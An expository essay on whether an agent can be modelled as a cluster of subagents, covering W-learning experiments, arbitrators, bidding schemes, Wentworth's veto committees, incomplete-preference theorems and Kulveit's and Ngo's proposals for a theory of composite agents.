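Yet W=Q scored 15.313, well ahead of W-learning. Humphrys argues that this is because such detours are rare in the house. Almost every member wants to move in some direction. If two moves are nearly equally good for member 1, they probably point roughly the same way, in which case they will be about equally good for member 2 too, and the 0 in the table would be more like 0.8.

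W-learning also scored lower because each member sensed only part of the state. The fire member senses the smoke but not the dirt, so it can't detect whether the dirt member is about to move the robot towards the fire or away from it. It therefore sends the same W in both cases, an average of the two losses. When Humphrys used neural networks to let each W depend on the full state, the score rose to 14.871.

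Negotiated W-learning gets the same precision without the extra memory. All the members of the house robot choose from the same nine actions, so each can look up how much it would lose from another member's choice instead of learning this from experience. A randomly chosen member starts as leader with a W of zero. Each of the others then works out how much it would lose if the leader's action were taken instead of its own favourite. If the largest of these losses is greater than the leader's W, the member with that loss becomes the leader and takes the loss as its W. This repeats until no member's loss is greater than the leader's W. In the table above, if member 1 starts, member 2 would lose 0.9, so it takes over. Member 1 would then lose only 0.1, which is not enough to replace member 2.

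With the best combination of rewards found, this method scored 18.212, the highest of all. It took 2.3 rounds per decision on average, and with eight members it could take at most nine.

| Method | Who decides | Values stored, if kept in tables | Points per 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single Q-learner | One learner | 10,800,000 | 6.285 |
| Hand-written program | A fixed order of goals | none | 8.612 |
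| W-learning | The member with the largest learned loss | 1,600 | 13.446 |
| Hierarchical Q-learning | A switch trained on the score | 9,601,440 | 13.641 |
| W-learning, full state | The same, with more precise losses | 9,601,440 | 14.871 |
| W=Q | The member that expects the most | 1,440 | 15.313 |
| Negotiated W-learning | The member with the strongest objection | 1,440 | 18.212 |

### How much the scores prove

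Humphrys concludes that selfish members are justified because they are better than an overall reward function at spotting opportunities. The experiments support a weaker conclusion, for two reasons. First, the four competitive methods had eight members with carefully chosen rewards, while the switch had five members to pick from, so the scores reflect more than the rule for taking turns. Second, the genetic search judged each combination by the robot's overall score, so that score helped determine how strongly each member could compete, even though the gate had no access to it.

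Humphrys acknowledges this, and notes that the search needs the score only to test finished robots, so the score could be implicit in the environment, as survival is for animals. This is an advantage for the members, which can each deal with only a small part of the world. But it gives no reason to expect good behaviour from members whose strengths nobody has tuned, such as control programs from different companies.

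Humphrys described two more methods without testing them. One picks the action with the largest sum of action values, and the other follows the member whose choice causes the others the least total loss. He expected that, with many members, the majority would overrule even a member about to lose its goal for good, and that the robot might dither between goals without finishing any. Yet Simpkins and Isbell report that negotiated W-learning has done worse than summed values on problems like their bunny-and-wolf world, so the best rule probably depends on the world.

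In a more recent comparison, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2023) used deep neural networks to simulate agents that had to keep several bodily variables near their ideal levels. Some agents were single learners trained on one overall measure of success, while modular agents had a separate learner for each need. The modular agents coped better when the environment changed and when the number of needs grew. They also explored without any added randomness, since satisfying one need took the agent to places where it could learn about the others. Their learners didn't take turns, because the agent chose actions by adding up the values that all of them assigned to each action. The experiments therefore support dividing up the learning, but don't show whether only one learner should act at a time.

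### An arbitrator with its own reward

Simpkins and Isbell designed Arbi-Q for members whose rewards are on different scales. It again uses a switch that learns, called the arbitrator. The programmer writes a separate reward function for the arbitrator, and this function may be unrelated to the members' rewards.

For the bunny, Simpkins and Isbell call this goal "LiveLongProsper", and they reward the arbitrator with the same score they use to judge the bunny's performance. Arbi-Q scored about as well as adding up the values, and unlike that method, it did no worse when Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf member's rewards by 10. It also worked equally well whether the members used Sarsa or Q-learning, because the arbitrator doesn't use their action values.

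Arbi-Q is a good test of loriphos's worry that a cluster may collapse into one agent. As far as its goal is concerned, this cluster does seem to be just one agent. The arbitrator uses the members as skills, and its reward alone determines what counts as success. It would keep the same goal if a programmer replaced both members. The method's main strength also supports this view. If multiplying a member's rewards by 10 has no effect on the cluster's choices, then the strength of that member's preferences has no effect either.

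The members still limit what the cluster can do. Suppose the food is to the north, the wolf is in between, and the best move is a step east, which avoids the wolf with only a small detour. If the food member picks north and the wolf member picks south, the arbitrator cannot choose east, though a single learner with the same reward could. Simpkins and Isbell list this as the first limitation of their method. So the cluster is one agent with the arbitrator's reward and a restricted set of actions, and it falls short of the best policy whenever no member suggests the best move.

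In return, the arbitrator has less to learn than a single learner would. If it looks at the full state, it needs one value per member in each state rather than one per action, so with two members and four directions its table is half the size. The saving disappears if there are as many members as actions. Simpkins and Isbell tested the method only in this small world.

The objection doesn't apply to the gate in W-learning, which compares numbers and has no goal that the members could serve. But the comparison works only if the numbers are comparable, which is the problem Arbi-Q was meant to solve. A designer can either give the arbitrator a goal and ignore how strongly each member prefers an action, or give it no goal and adjust the strength of every member.

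### Members that own states

When the contests in W-learning have ended, each state has an agent that chooses the action there. A reply to the 2019 post models clusters in this way, using a model the commenter had sketched earlier to describe inconsistent agents, especially humans. Each state has its own reward function, which assigns a value to every state, and a separate player who chooses the action there. The natural solution to the game between these players is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice.

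If all the players have the same reward function, every equilibrium of this game is optimal. That is not true of games in general. For example, two friends who want to meet may keep going to the worse of two cafés, because neither gains by switching alone. But in this game the owners of states never act at the same time, so if one of them has a better action available, given what the others do, it can take that action and everybody benefits. The condition for equilibrium is then the same as the condition for an optimal policy of a single agent.

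When the members of a cluster have different goals, they can waste a lot of effort. Suppose the delivery robot has a charge member and a parcel member, and is always either at the dock or at the door. The charge member gets 1 point for each step that ends at the dock, and the parcel member gets 1 point for each step that ends at the door. Every move takes 0.6 points from each of them. The member that is worse off controls the robot, so the parcel member controls it at the dock and the charge member controls it at the door.

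Suppose both members look only one step ahead. At the dock, the parcel member compares 0 for staying with 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 for moving, and sends the robot to the door. There the charge member makes the same calculation and sends it back. After ten steps, each member has gained 5 points and lost 6 from moving, for a total of −1. If the robot had spent five steps at the dock and then five at the door, each would have had 5 − 0.6 = 4.4. Both members prefer this plan, so the cluster's behaviour is dominated, even though each member always chooses correctly by its own one-step standard.

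Foresight changes the outcome without making it much fairer. If the members discount later rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, the parcel member expects the charge member to reverse its move. It would gain 0.4 at once and lose 0.6 a step later, which is discounted to 0.54, so it leaves the robot at the dock. The pointless journeys stop, but the robot never delivers anything. If each move takes only 0.2 points from each member, even members with foresight keep undoing each other's work, because the parcel member gains 0.8 at once and loses only 0.18 through the return trip. Over ten steps each member gets 3 points, whereas five steps in a row at each place would give it 4.8.

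Economists call an agent dynamically inconsistent if it makes plans that it later abandons. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* treats the successive selves of such an agent as players with different utility functions, an idea that goes back to a 1955 paper by Robert Strotz. *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* counts an agent as inconsistent between two times if, at the earlier time, it would pay to restrict its choices at the later one. The delivery robot is inconsistent by this definition. Before the robot leaves the dock, a parcel member with foresight would pay to have the dock locked for the next five steps. Once the robot is outside, the charge member would pay to have the dock unlocked. A locksmith could collect both fees and leave the dock unlocked, as it was at the start, unless the parcel member foresaw the second payment.

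People pay for such locks. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (2018) gives the example of someone who hires a personal trainer to force them out of bed at six in the morning. An agent that could carry out yesterday's plan would not need the trainer. The paper also points out that dynamic inconsistency cannot arise in an agent that maximises one stable utility function and discounts the future at a constant rate. A cluster whose members own states and want different things therefore need not act like any such agent, which sets it apart from Arbi-Q and from the view that every good cluster is a single maximiser.

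A cluster whose members take turns may also be unstable. In *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*, Armstrong (2017) asks how to resolve the inconsistency in a human whose reward changes over time. Vanessa Kosoy commented that freezing the present reward seems correct by definition, because an agent that has to design its successor will want the successor to share its current goal. By the same reasoning, if the parcel member could reprogram the robot during its turn at the dock, it would abolish the charge member's turns.

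The model of state ownership gives a clear account of what an inconsistent cluster would do, but the equilibrium that predicts its behaviour can be hard to compute. Gan, Hennes and colleagues (2023) studied an agent whose discount factor varies over time, and treated each time step as an independent decision maker with its own discount factor. They sought a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which every decision is the best one from that point on, given how later decision makers will respond. They proved that one always exists, but also that computing it is EXPTIME-hard, meaning that the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Lesmana and Pun (2021), in *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems*, developed a framework for learning such equilibria. One obstacle they describe is that the values at different times no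 longer have the simple recursive relationship on which ordinary Q-learning depends.

### Buying the right to act

The robot's members undo each other's moves because the member in control has no stake in what the next one can do. Eric Baum's Hayek machine, a program from the late 1990s, creates that stake by having each member sell control to the next. At every step, the members bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner, acts, keeps any reward from the world, and then receives the next winner's bid. Members that lose all their money disappear, and successful ones produce altered copies of themselves.

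Suppose a delivery earns 10 points when the robot hands over the parcel. A member that is good at handing over parcels can bid 9 for control of a robot at the customer's door. A driving member that can sell control for 9 there can bid 8 for a robot that has just left the dock. The member that gets the robot out of the dock receives the 8, although it plays no part in the handover. A member that drove the robot back to the dock would have to sell control for less than it had paid, and would eventually run out of points. The payments carry information about the final reward back to earlier steps, much as action values do in Q-learning.

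When the winner pays its own bid, each member has to guess what its rivals will bid, because it wants to bid just enough to beat them. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Kaushik and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. A member's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays. It does best to bid exactly what control is worth to it, because it may miss a profitable turn if it bids less and may win at a loss if it bids more.

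This can underpay the seller. If the handover member values having the robot at the customer's door at 10, but no other member would pay more than 2, the driving member gets only 2 for bringing it there. It may profit more from taking the robot somewhere else, even if that is worse for the cluster. Chang and colleagues solved this by giving every member an identical copy. Both copies of the handover member bid 10, so the winner pays 10 and the driving member receives the full value of its work. They proved that there is then a Nash equilibrium in which all the members bid truthfully and the cluster follows an optimal policy for the overall reward. In experiments, they also found signs that such a cluster could adapt to a new task more efficiently than a single learner.

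The theorem doesn't guarantee that members learning by trial and error will reach this equilibrium. But it shows that a simple rule for taking turns, applied by an arbitrator with no utility function, can in principle produce the behaviour of a single maximiser. It does so by making all the members seek profit instead of their own separate goals, and the money ultimately comes from one overall reward. Unless the world also paid for charging, a charge member that valued a full battery for its own sake would keep paying for time at the dock until its money ran out. The auction would eliminate that member without reconciling its goal with the others'.

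## The view that a cluster is a committee in which every member has a veto

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group can rank every pair of lotteries. Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, dropped that assumption. He argued that a system can leave some options unranked, and so have no utility function, without being exploitable. He proposed describing such a system as a committee of utility maximisers in which every member has a veto. He has since changed his mind about whether such a committee would last, because its members could gain by making contracts with each other.

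### Refusing to trade in either direction

Wentworth's example is someone choosing pizza toppings. She prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either alone. Between pepperoni and mushroom, she keeps whichever she already has, so nobody can lead her through a series of trades back to where she started, as the dealer did with the stamp collector.

As with the pyramids and the panda, this isn't indifference. If someone offers this eater a large pepperoni pizza for her small mushroom one, she may still refuse to give up the mushrooms, even though she prefers a large pepperoni pizza to a small one. If "no preference" meant equal utility, the mushroom pizza would have the same utility as both the small and the large pepperoni pizzas, so those two would have equal utility, which contradicts her preference for the large one. Wentworth and Lorell (2023)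 point out in *Why Not Subagents?* that this problem arises whenever an agent prefers B to A but can't rank some third option against either. With only the four original pizzas, a utility function would nearly work, since pepperoni and mushroom could have equal utilities and the eater could be slightly reluctant to trade.

An observer can always number a finite set of options so that the eater never willingly moves to a lower number. For example, cheese could be 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3. Wentworth calls this a "weak" utility function. But swapping the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom would work just as well. An observer who uses a weak utility function treats the missing preference as one they haven't found out yet, although the eater may really prefer to keep what she has.

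### Building the committee

Now a committee of two replaces the eater. One member wants pepperoni and doesn't care about mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms and doesn't care about pepperoni.

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee accepts a change only if it lowers neither member's utility. A swap from pepperoni to mushroom costs the first member a point, and the reverse swap costs the second member a point, so one of them vetoes each swap. The committee accepts any change that raises one member's utility without lowering the other's. It can't return to its starting point at a loss, because no member's utility ever falls.

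Wentworth claims that a committee like this can represent any consistent preferences, by which he means any without cycles. The construction has three steps.

1. Draw a point for each option, and an arrow from A to B wherever the system would willingly give up A for B. The system prefers B to A if there is a route along the arrows from A to B. No route may lead back to its starting point.
2. Write down several complete rankings of the options, each of which agrees with every arrow. For the pizzas there are two: cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both; and cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both.
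3. Make each ranking the utility function of one member. An option's positions in the rankings are then its coordinates in a space with one dimension per member, and the system prefers B to A exactly when B is higher in every dimension.

A committee can always reproduce the system's preferences when the number of options is finite. Suppose the system can't rank A and B. Adding an arrow from A to B can't create a circle, because that would require an existing route from B to A, and the system would then already rank A above B. So there is a complete ranking that puts B above A and agrees with all the original arrows. By the same reasoning, there is one that puts A above B. If the committee has a member with each ranking, it will refuse to trade A for B or B for A. Two members for each unranked pair are therefore always enough, and usually far fewer are needed.

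The veto rule doesn't determine every choice. If the eater has a cheese pizza and a waiter offers her either pepperoni or mushroom, neither member vetoes either option. When a reader raised this, Wentworth replied that the choice depends on the system's internal structure, which its preferences don't describe.

### How many members it takes

The order dimension of a set of preferences is the smallest number of committee members that can represent it. Mathematicians have studied order dimension since 1941. The pizza example has order dimension 2. With infinitely many options, the committee may need infinitely many members.

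Some preferences take many members to represent, even when there are few options. Suppose a restaurant has four toppings and sells only pizzas with a single topping and pizzas with every topping but one. A customer prefers one pizza to another only if it has all of the other's toppings and more. She can't rank the olive pizza against the one with everything but olives, so at least one member must put the olive pizza higher. Likewise, at least one member must put the onion pizza above the one with everything but onions.

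No single member can rank the olive pizza above everything-but-olives and also rank the onion pizza above everything-but-onions. Everything-but-olives includes onions, so it ranks above the onion pizza, and everything-but-onions includes olives, so it ranks above the olive pizza. The member's ranking would therefore be circular. Each topping needs its own member, so four toppings require four members, and 20 toppings require 20 members for a menu of only 40 pizzas.

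This matters because the number of possible states of the world is enormous. If a person's committee had to grow in proportion to that number, it would be too large for a brain to hold. But a restaurant that sold every combination of 20 toppings would have over a million pizzas, and the eater would still need only 20 committee members. The view is therefore plausible for people only if they, like the eater, care about a fairly small number of features. That seems likely enough, although nobody has measured the order dimension of a person's preferences.

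Finding the smallest committee can also be hard. A fast method exists for checking whether two members are enough, but for three or any larger fixed number the problem is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for all large cases. An observer with a complete list of a system's preferences might still not be able to work out how few members could produce them.

### Hidden state

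*Why Subagents?* uses unranked options mainly to explain path dependence, where a system's present preferences depend on how it reached its present state. Wentworth imagines preferring New York to Boston after arriving from Washington, but Boston to New York after arriving from Philadelphia. An observer who records only the choices between New York and Boston, and not the route, sees circular preferences, with each city preferred to the other.

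The circle disappears if the traveller's starting point counts as part of the state. There are then two versions of New York and two of Boston, one for each starting point. The traveller from Washington prefers New York, and the traveller from Philadelphia prefers Boston. No journey can change where the traveller came from, so there are no preferences between the Washington versions and the Philadelphia versions. A committee of two can represent these preferences. Both members agree on which city is better for each starting point, but one ranks both Philadelphia versions above both Washington versions, and the other does the opposite.

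The same method covers a stamp collector who notices that she is going in circles and stops. She may hold stamp A again, but her memory has changed, so her full state is new.

However, the method needs a limit. If the whole of the past counts as part of the state, no system returns to an earlier state, and even a collector who pays 30 cents a round for ever has no cyclic preferences. Some member of her committee would just have to prefer "stamp A after three trades" to "stamp A before any trades", even with less money. An observer can say that someone has exploited her only after deciding that the number of past trades isn't something she could reasonably value. Wentworth's argument works best where the hidden state is a real part of the system with its own effects on behaviour, as in his main example, the financial market.

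### A market without a utility function

The hidden state of a market is the distribution of wealth among its traders. Suppose Ann spends all her money on coffee and Ben spends all of his on tea. Two different histories leave them with different amounts of money and lead to different prices.

| | First history | Second history |
|---|---|---|
| Price of coffee and of tea | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1.5 |
| Ann's money | 150 | 100 |
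| Ben's money | 100 | 210 |
| What they buy together | 150 coffee, 100 tea | 100 coffee, 140 tea |
| Total spending | 250 | 310 |
| Cost of the other history's purchases | 240 | 300 |

In each history, the pair could have bought what they buy in the other history and had 10 left over. A single agent that always wanted more of both goods would therefore have to prefer each set of purchases to the other, which no utility function over the total amounts of coffee and tea allows. Yet Ann and Ben are each consistent, and neither will accept a trade that leaves them worse off.

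Unlike the members of the pizza committee, each trader in a market cares only about their own goods. Suppose an outsider offers 5,000 dollars for five shares. The shares could come from any trader who holds them, and the traders could divide the money in many ways. The market can accept if at least one division leaves nobody worse off. But the traders will never agree simply to move wealth from one of them to another, because the loser would veto it. So the market can't prefer one distribution of wealth to another, just as the traveller can't prefer one starting point to another.

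In economics, a representative agent is a single agent whose choices match those of a whole market. The example of Ann and Ben shows that some markets don't have one, which is enough to support Wentworth's claim that markets don't have a utility function in general, but it doesn't show that no market has one. For example, if Ann and Ben would both spend an extra dollar in the same way, the division of wealth between them wouldn't affect what they bought in total.

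In other markets, the changes in wealth look like learning. Suppose two traders with 50 dollars each bet on a coin. One thinks the probability of heads is 80 per cent, and the other thinks it is 40 per cent. If each divides their money between heads and tails in proportion to their own probabilities, the market's probability of heads is the average, 60 per cent. After the coin lands heads, the first trader has about 67 dollars and the second about 33. A single agent that began with equal confidence in the two theories would now give them probabilities of about 67 and 33 per cent. The market is therefore path dependent in the same way as a single agent that updates its beliefs.

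Wentworth and Lorell report that most economists now deny that most real markets have a representative agent. Wentworth needs a stronger result, that markets can be unexploitable and still have no utility function of any kind, and this has less support in the literature. Readers of the 2019 post who searched for a general proof found only a paper that ruled out a restricted type of utility function. Wentworth's informal argument is convincing if the traders can only exchange goods, but he later doubted that this was the right model.

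### Members or only a description

A system that can be described as a committee doesn't necessarily contain one. A commenter on the post objected that people who believe the mind has parts mean more than that its preferences are incomplete and free of cycles. A system might also leave options unranked because it lacks the information or time to compare them. An observer could still model it as a committee, but would have no reason to expect its "members" to bargain or do anything else that real agents do. In the traveller's committee, for example, one member prefers having come from Philadelphia, and it is hard to imagine such a member existing in anyone's head.

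The first of Wentworth's two replies was that the absence of cycles seriously restricts behaviour. He compared it to an electric field, in which moving a charge between two points takes the same energy by every route. Most fields one could write down don't have this property. So the claim that a system acts like a committee with vetoes could turn out to be false. If hidden state is limited, this answers the objection that the theory fits everything, but it doesn't show that the system has members inside it.

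The second reply was that evolution can improve a committee by small steps without passing through wasteful designs. If a system really consists of utility maximisers with vetoes, a mutation that changes one member's utility function produces a different committee, which still won't waste resources by going in circles. A system built in some other way avoids circles only if its parts happen to be set correctly, and most mutations would upset those settings. Wentworth conjectured that systems generally won't evolve to behave like a committee unless they are also structured like one.

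This is a reasonable argument for building a system out of utility functions, but it doesn't favour having several, because a system with one utility function also avoids circles, whatever that function becomes. The argument also assumes that mutations don't change the veto rule. If a mutation replaced it with majority voting among three members, circles could return through Condorcet's paradox. Wentworth agreed with another commenter that the system avoids circles mostly because of the unanimity rule, and that the members by themselves contribute little.

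Wentworth would bet that if a future AI system could work out a person's preferences from a complete map of the connections in their brain, it would find several optimisers that negotiate, not just one. He suggested in the comments that each optimiser usually has a veto over decisions that directly affect what it optimises for, which would fit people's refusal to trade off values they hold sacred. Nobody has carried out this test, and a person who can't compare two things would probably also refuse to trade one for the other.

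### Adding uncertainty

*Why Subagents?* deals only with choices whose outcomes are certain. Wentworth conjectured that, under uncertainty, an unexploitable, path-dependent system can be represented by a committee of Bayesian utility maximisers, each updating its own probabilities on evidence. Economists and statisticians had already proved results close to this conjecture, though he called the problem wide open.

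Doubts about complete preferences are as old as expected utility theory. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves thought the assumption "very dubious", and that Robert Aumann worked out the first systematic theory without it in 1962. For lotteries with known probabilities, the main result comes from Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*. They kept the other standard axioms and showed that there is then a set U of utility functions such that lottery p is at least as good as lottery q exactly when

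E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in U,

where E_p[u] is the expected value of u under p. If each function in U belongs to a member, this is the veto rule applied to expected utilities. For example, the pizza committee can't rank pepperoni and mushroom, but it prefers a 60 per cent chance of both toppings (with cheese otherwise) to a coin toss between pepperoni and mushroom. The first gamble gives each member an expected utility of 0.6, and the second gives each 0.5.

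The result does not always hold when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) considers lotteries that each have finitely many possible outcomes. It proves that a matching result holds if the full set of outcomes can be put in a list, even an endless one, but can fail if there are too many to list, as with the points on a line. These limits hardly matter for a robot or a person with finitely many options.

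Wentworth's conjecture also lets members disagree about the probabilities. Nau (2006) studied this case in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, for a finite number of consequences and states of the world. Without completeness, the usual axioms give a set of functions v(s, c), each assigning a value to receiving consequence c in state s. A Bayesian's values must have the form p(s) × u(c), the probability of the state times the utility of the consequence. Without this form, a high value for an umbrella in the rain might mean that the member expects rain, or that it wants umbrellas more when it rains. The usual axioms guarantee only that at least one function in the set has this form. Nau showed that a set of Bayesians can represent the preferences exactly under a stronger axiom, which makes the values of consequences independent of the state.

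Harsanyi's theorem fails when members hold different beliefs, which is another reason for a committee to keep its vetoes. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (Nakamura, 2025) found that the problem persists for a broad class of incomplete preferences. A planner who combines such preferences has to ignore somebody unless everyone agrees on which probabilities are most plausible. One compromise is to merge the members' tastes but not their beliefs. *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) describes a proposal by Danan and colleagues in which the group combines its members' utility functions into one, as Harsanyi does, but prefers one option to another only if that option has higher expected utility under every member's probabilities.

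These theorems establish much of the committee structure Wentworth wanted, but they start from axioms about preferences, whereas his conjecture starts from the assumption that nobody can exploit the system and allows for hidden state. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid sure losses under uncertainty if it follows a suitable rule for choosing among plans. This shows that such an agent can be safe from exploitation, but proving the conjecture would require showing that every system safe from exploitation is equivalent to a committee of Bayesians.

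## The view that composite agents need a theory of their own

A company may pursue growth until all its employees are worse off. Neither a single utility function nor a committee with vetoes can describe such a company. If the company maximised a weighted sum of its employees' utilities, as Harsanyi's theorem requires, it would never choose an option that they all liked less than another available one. If each employee had a veto, any one of them would have stopped the company. Some researchers therefore want a separate theory of agents made of agents, which would also cover cases where the whole works against its parts or they work against it.

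### Hierarchical agency

In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit discusses systems in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents, such as a corporation and its departments or a state and its citizens. He calls the whole a superagent and the parts subagents. A superagent can have much less agency than any of its subagents, as with a university's tea appreciation society and its members.

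Kulveit thinks that mathematics has no good way to describe composite agents. He argues that a suitable theory should use the same type of object at every level. A theory in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract is not an agent and cannot become a member of something larger. The objects must also represent goals and beliefs. He likes Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, a formalism for the choices open to an agent and its environment, but finds them better suited to actions than to goals.

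The theory must also describe how the levels relate to each other, in both directions. A corporation and its employees may believe different things. The corporation may want its employees to be more loyal because that would help it, while an employee may want the corporation to change course. The levels can be in open conflict, or the superagent can gain agency at the subagents' expense. A weighted sum of the subagents' utility functions meets the requirement of using one type of object, since the sum is also a utility function, but it can't describe a superagent that turns against all its subagents at once.

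Kulveit compares the current understanding of composite agents to the understanding of conflict before game theory, when knowledge was scattered across military manuals, gambling, board games and ethics. He hopes for a similar breakthrough, and would eventually like to define what it means for a superagent to be kind to its subagents. Some people seem to run an internal dictatorship that suppresses many of their own motives, while others look for arrangements that all their motives can accept. The same question could arise for a language model with one part concerned with being helpful and another with being harmless. If the model helps to prepare its own training data, the balance between these parts may shift, and Kulveit would like to be able to say when such a shift is fair.

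Existing theories have some of the features Kulveit wants. His essay is an edited conversation with the AI model Claude, and it is Claude who objects that game theory treats players, coalitions and games as different types of object. Kulveit brings up active inference, a theory from neuroscience that expresses nearly everything as beliefs and, in some versions, has predictions and control flowing both up and down the levels of the brain. He mentions only its advantages. Richard Ngo, who left OpenAI to do independent research, makes the case against it. He wants a "scale-free" theory, meaning one that holds at every level from the parts to the whole.

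### Coalitional agency

In active inference, each level of the brain predicts the activity of the level below, which sends back the prediction errors. An agent can remove an error by changing its belief or by acting to make the belief true. A goal is a belief so rigid that acting to make it true is easier than changing it. For example, a thirsty person firmly predicts that they will have a drink, so they fetch one. If we set aside the value of gathering information and define an outcome's utility as the logarithm of its predicted probability, expected utility maximisation becomes a special case of active inference.

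Ngo admires this, but objects that active inference assumes the parts of an agent cooperate and allows strategic behaviour only between agents. Goals within one mind also compete, and a goal that can learn will learn to win. A theory that allows strategy between people but not within them treats the individual person as a special level.

He objects to expected utility maximisation on other grounds. The theory separates beliefs from goals, although agents build both from the same concepts and change both when those concepts change. It also fits badly with habits learned by trial and error, which an agent may follow long before it understands why they work. Finally, it gives a group of agents too few ways to combine into one.

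Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to how much they get, and want to merge into one maximiser of a weighted sum. Whoever has the larger weight gets all the cake. With equal weights, the merged agent is indifferent to who gets it, so a tiny bribe could make it give everything to one of them. They could toss a coin, but as in Diamond's example, a maximiser cannot prefer the toss to both of its results, and the loser would want to break the deal. The merged agent also has to find out how much each of them values cake, and either could lie about that.

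Ngo proposes that members should instead bargain over how to make decisions. Because they cannot foresee every situation, they can only agree on a procedure, not on an outcome for each case. The procedure should be incentive-compatible, meaning that each member does best by following it honestly. One example is "I cut, you choose". Members might also each take charge of one type of decision, or vote between two options.

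He starts from active inference and arrives at a more elaborate design with three mechanisms. One is a prediction market that combines the members' beliefs and lets a member with better information profit from it. Another is an auction that chooses actions, in which the winner pays for the right to carry out its plan and keeps the reward. A prediction market would not be enough for choosing actions, because a trader can profit from predicting one step of a plan, while a member that wants the plan to succeed needs control of every step.

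No later result could settle a bet about values, so the members vote on them. Ngo favours a random ballot, in which each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the vote. Two members with different favourites may then both gain by switching their votes to a compromise, and repeated deals could build larger coalitions. One drawback is that members have a reason to start from extreme positions so they can demand concessions for giving them up.

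Ngo conjectures that maximisers who bargained well would often settle on something like this design. An observer could then describe the market's prices as the coalition's beliefs and the results of its votes as its goals. He cites work by Andrew Critch in which maximisers with different beliefs bet their influence on who is right, so that power passes to the better predictors. This work supports the prediction market but not the other two mechanisms, and Ngo calls the whole proposal vague and tentative.

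### When a group has an intent

One reply to Kulveit proposes a test for whether a set of agents acts as a single agent. An agent's decision and the state of the world together produce an outcome through a known process, which may be random. The decision shows intent if, for some belief about the world and some utility function, it has a higher expected utility than every other decision. Under that belief, the state of the world may depend on the decision.

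The same test applies to a group, except that its members' joint decision replaces the single decision and the decisions of everyone outside the group count as part of the world. This meets the requirement that a whole and its parts should be the same type of object.

Two agents can each play heads, play tails or toss a fair coin. The outcome is the pair of faces, and nothing else affects it. If both toss, each decision taken alone shows intent. The first agent might want the faces to match, but believe that the second will play the opposite face if it plays heads or tails, and toss if it tosses. Tossing is then its only best decision, because it gives a one-half chance of a match, while playing heads or tails gives none. The second agent might want the faces to differ and believe that the first will copy whatever it does, so tossing is its only best decision too.

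Two agents that each choose by tossing a fair coin show no intent as a pair. The four combinations of heads and tails are equally likely, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four utilities. An average is never higher than the largest number in it, so the pair would do at least as well by always playing the best combination. If both agents play heads instead, their joint decision is the only best one under a utility of 1 for two heads and 0 for anything else, so they count as a single agent.

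The result depends heavily on what counts as the world, because each agent can hold odd beliefs about the other, but the pair has no other agent to hold such beliefs about. If beliefs could not depend on the agent's own decision, a lone agent's coin toss would fail the test too, since the expected utility of tossing would be the average of those for heads and tails. The test is also easy to pass, since two strangers who always play heads have a collective intent by this definition. The reply calls the model extremely simplistic and suggests that a full theory may first need a better account of single agents. It does show that a group can lack intent even when every member has it.

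### Agents as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) is a much more developed attempt. It borrows from active inference the idea that an agent predicts the outcomes it wants to bring about. An agent is therefore modelled as a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and it acts by drawing an outcome from that distribution. The utility of an outcome o to member i is log Pᵢ(o), the logarithm of the probability the member gives it. Lee and colleagues choose this measure because training adjusts a language model to raise the log-probability of its training text.

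To form a composite agent, each member gets a weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The composite's distribution is the logarithmic pool

P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. This amounts to taking the weighted average of the members' utilities and turning the result back into probabilities. The final layer of most neural networks converts scores into probabilities in the same way, so whenever several parts of a network add their scores together, the network is forming a logarithmic pool. The pool also gives members something close to a veto. If one member with a positive weight gives an outcome no chance at all, so does the composite.

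A member benefits if its expected utility is higher when the outcome comes from the pool than when it comes from the member's own distribution. The difference is its welfare gap,

Δᵢ = Σ P(o) log Pᵢ(o) − Σ Pᵢ(o) log Pᵢ(o),

where both sums run over all outcomes. Lee and colleagues ask when every member can have a positive gap.

The delivery robot illustrates their construction for two equally weighted members and three outcomes. Both members strongly favour the short round, but each gives some probability to an outcome that the other almost rules out. The last column shows the linear pool, which averages the members' probabilities.

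| Outcome | Charge member | Parcel member | Logarithmic pool | Linear pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a short round | 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.978 | 0.899 |
| Stays at the dock | 0.100 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |
| Makes a long round | 0.001 | 0.100 | 0.011 | 0.0505 |

Before rescaling, the logarithmic pool gives docking and the long round √(0.1 × 0.001) = 0.01 each, while the short round keeps 0.899. Dividing these by their total, 0.919, gives the column in the table. With natural logarithms, the three outcomes are worth −0.11, −2.30 and −6.91 to the charge member. Its expected utility is −0.33 under its own distribution and −0.20 under the pool, a gain of 0.13. By symmetry, the parcel member gains the same amount.

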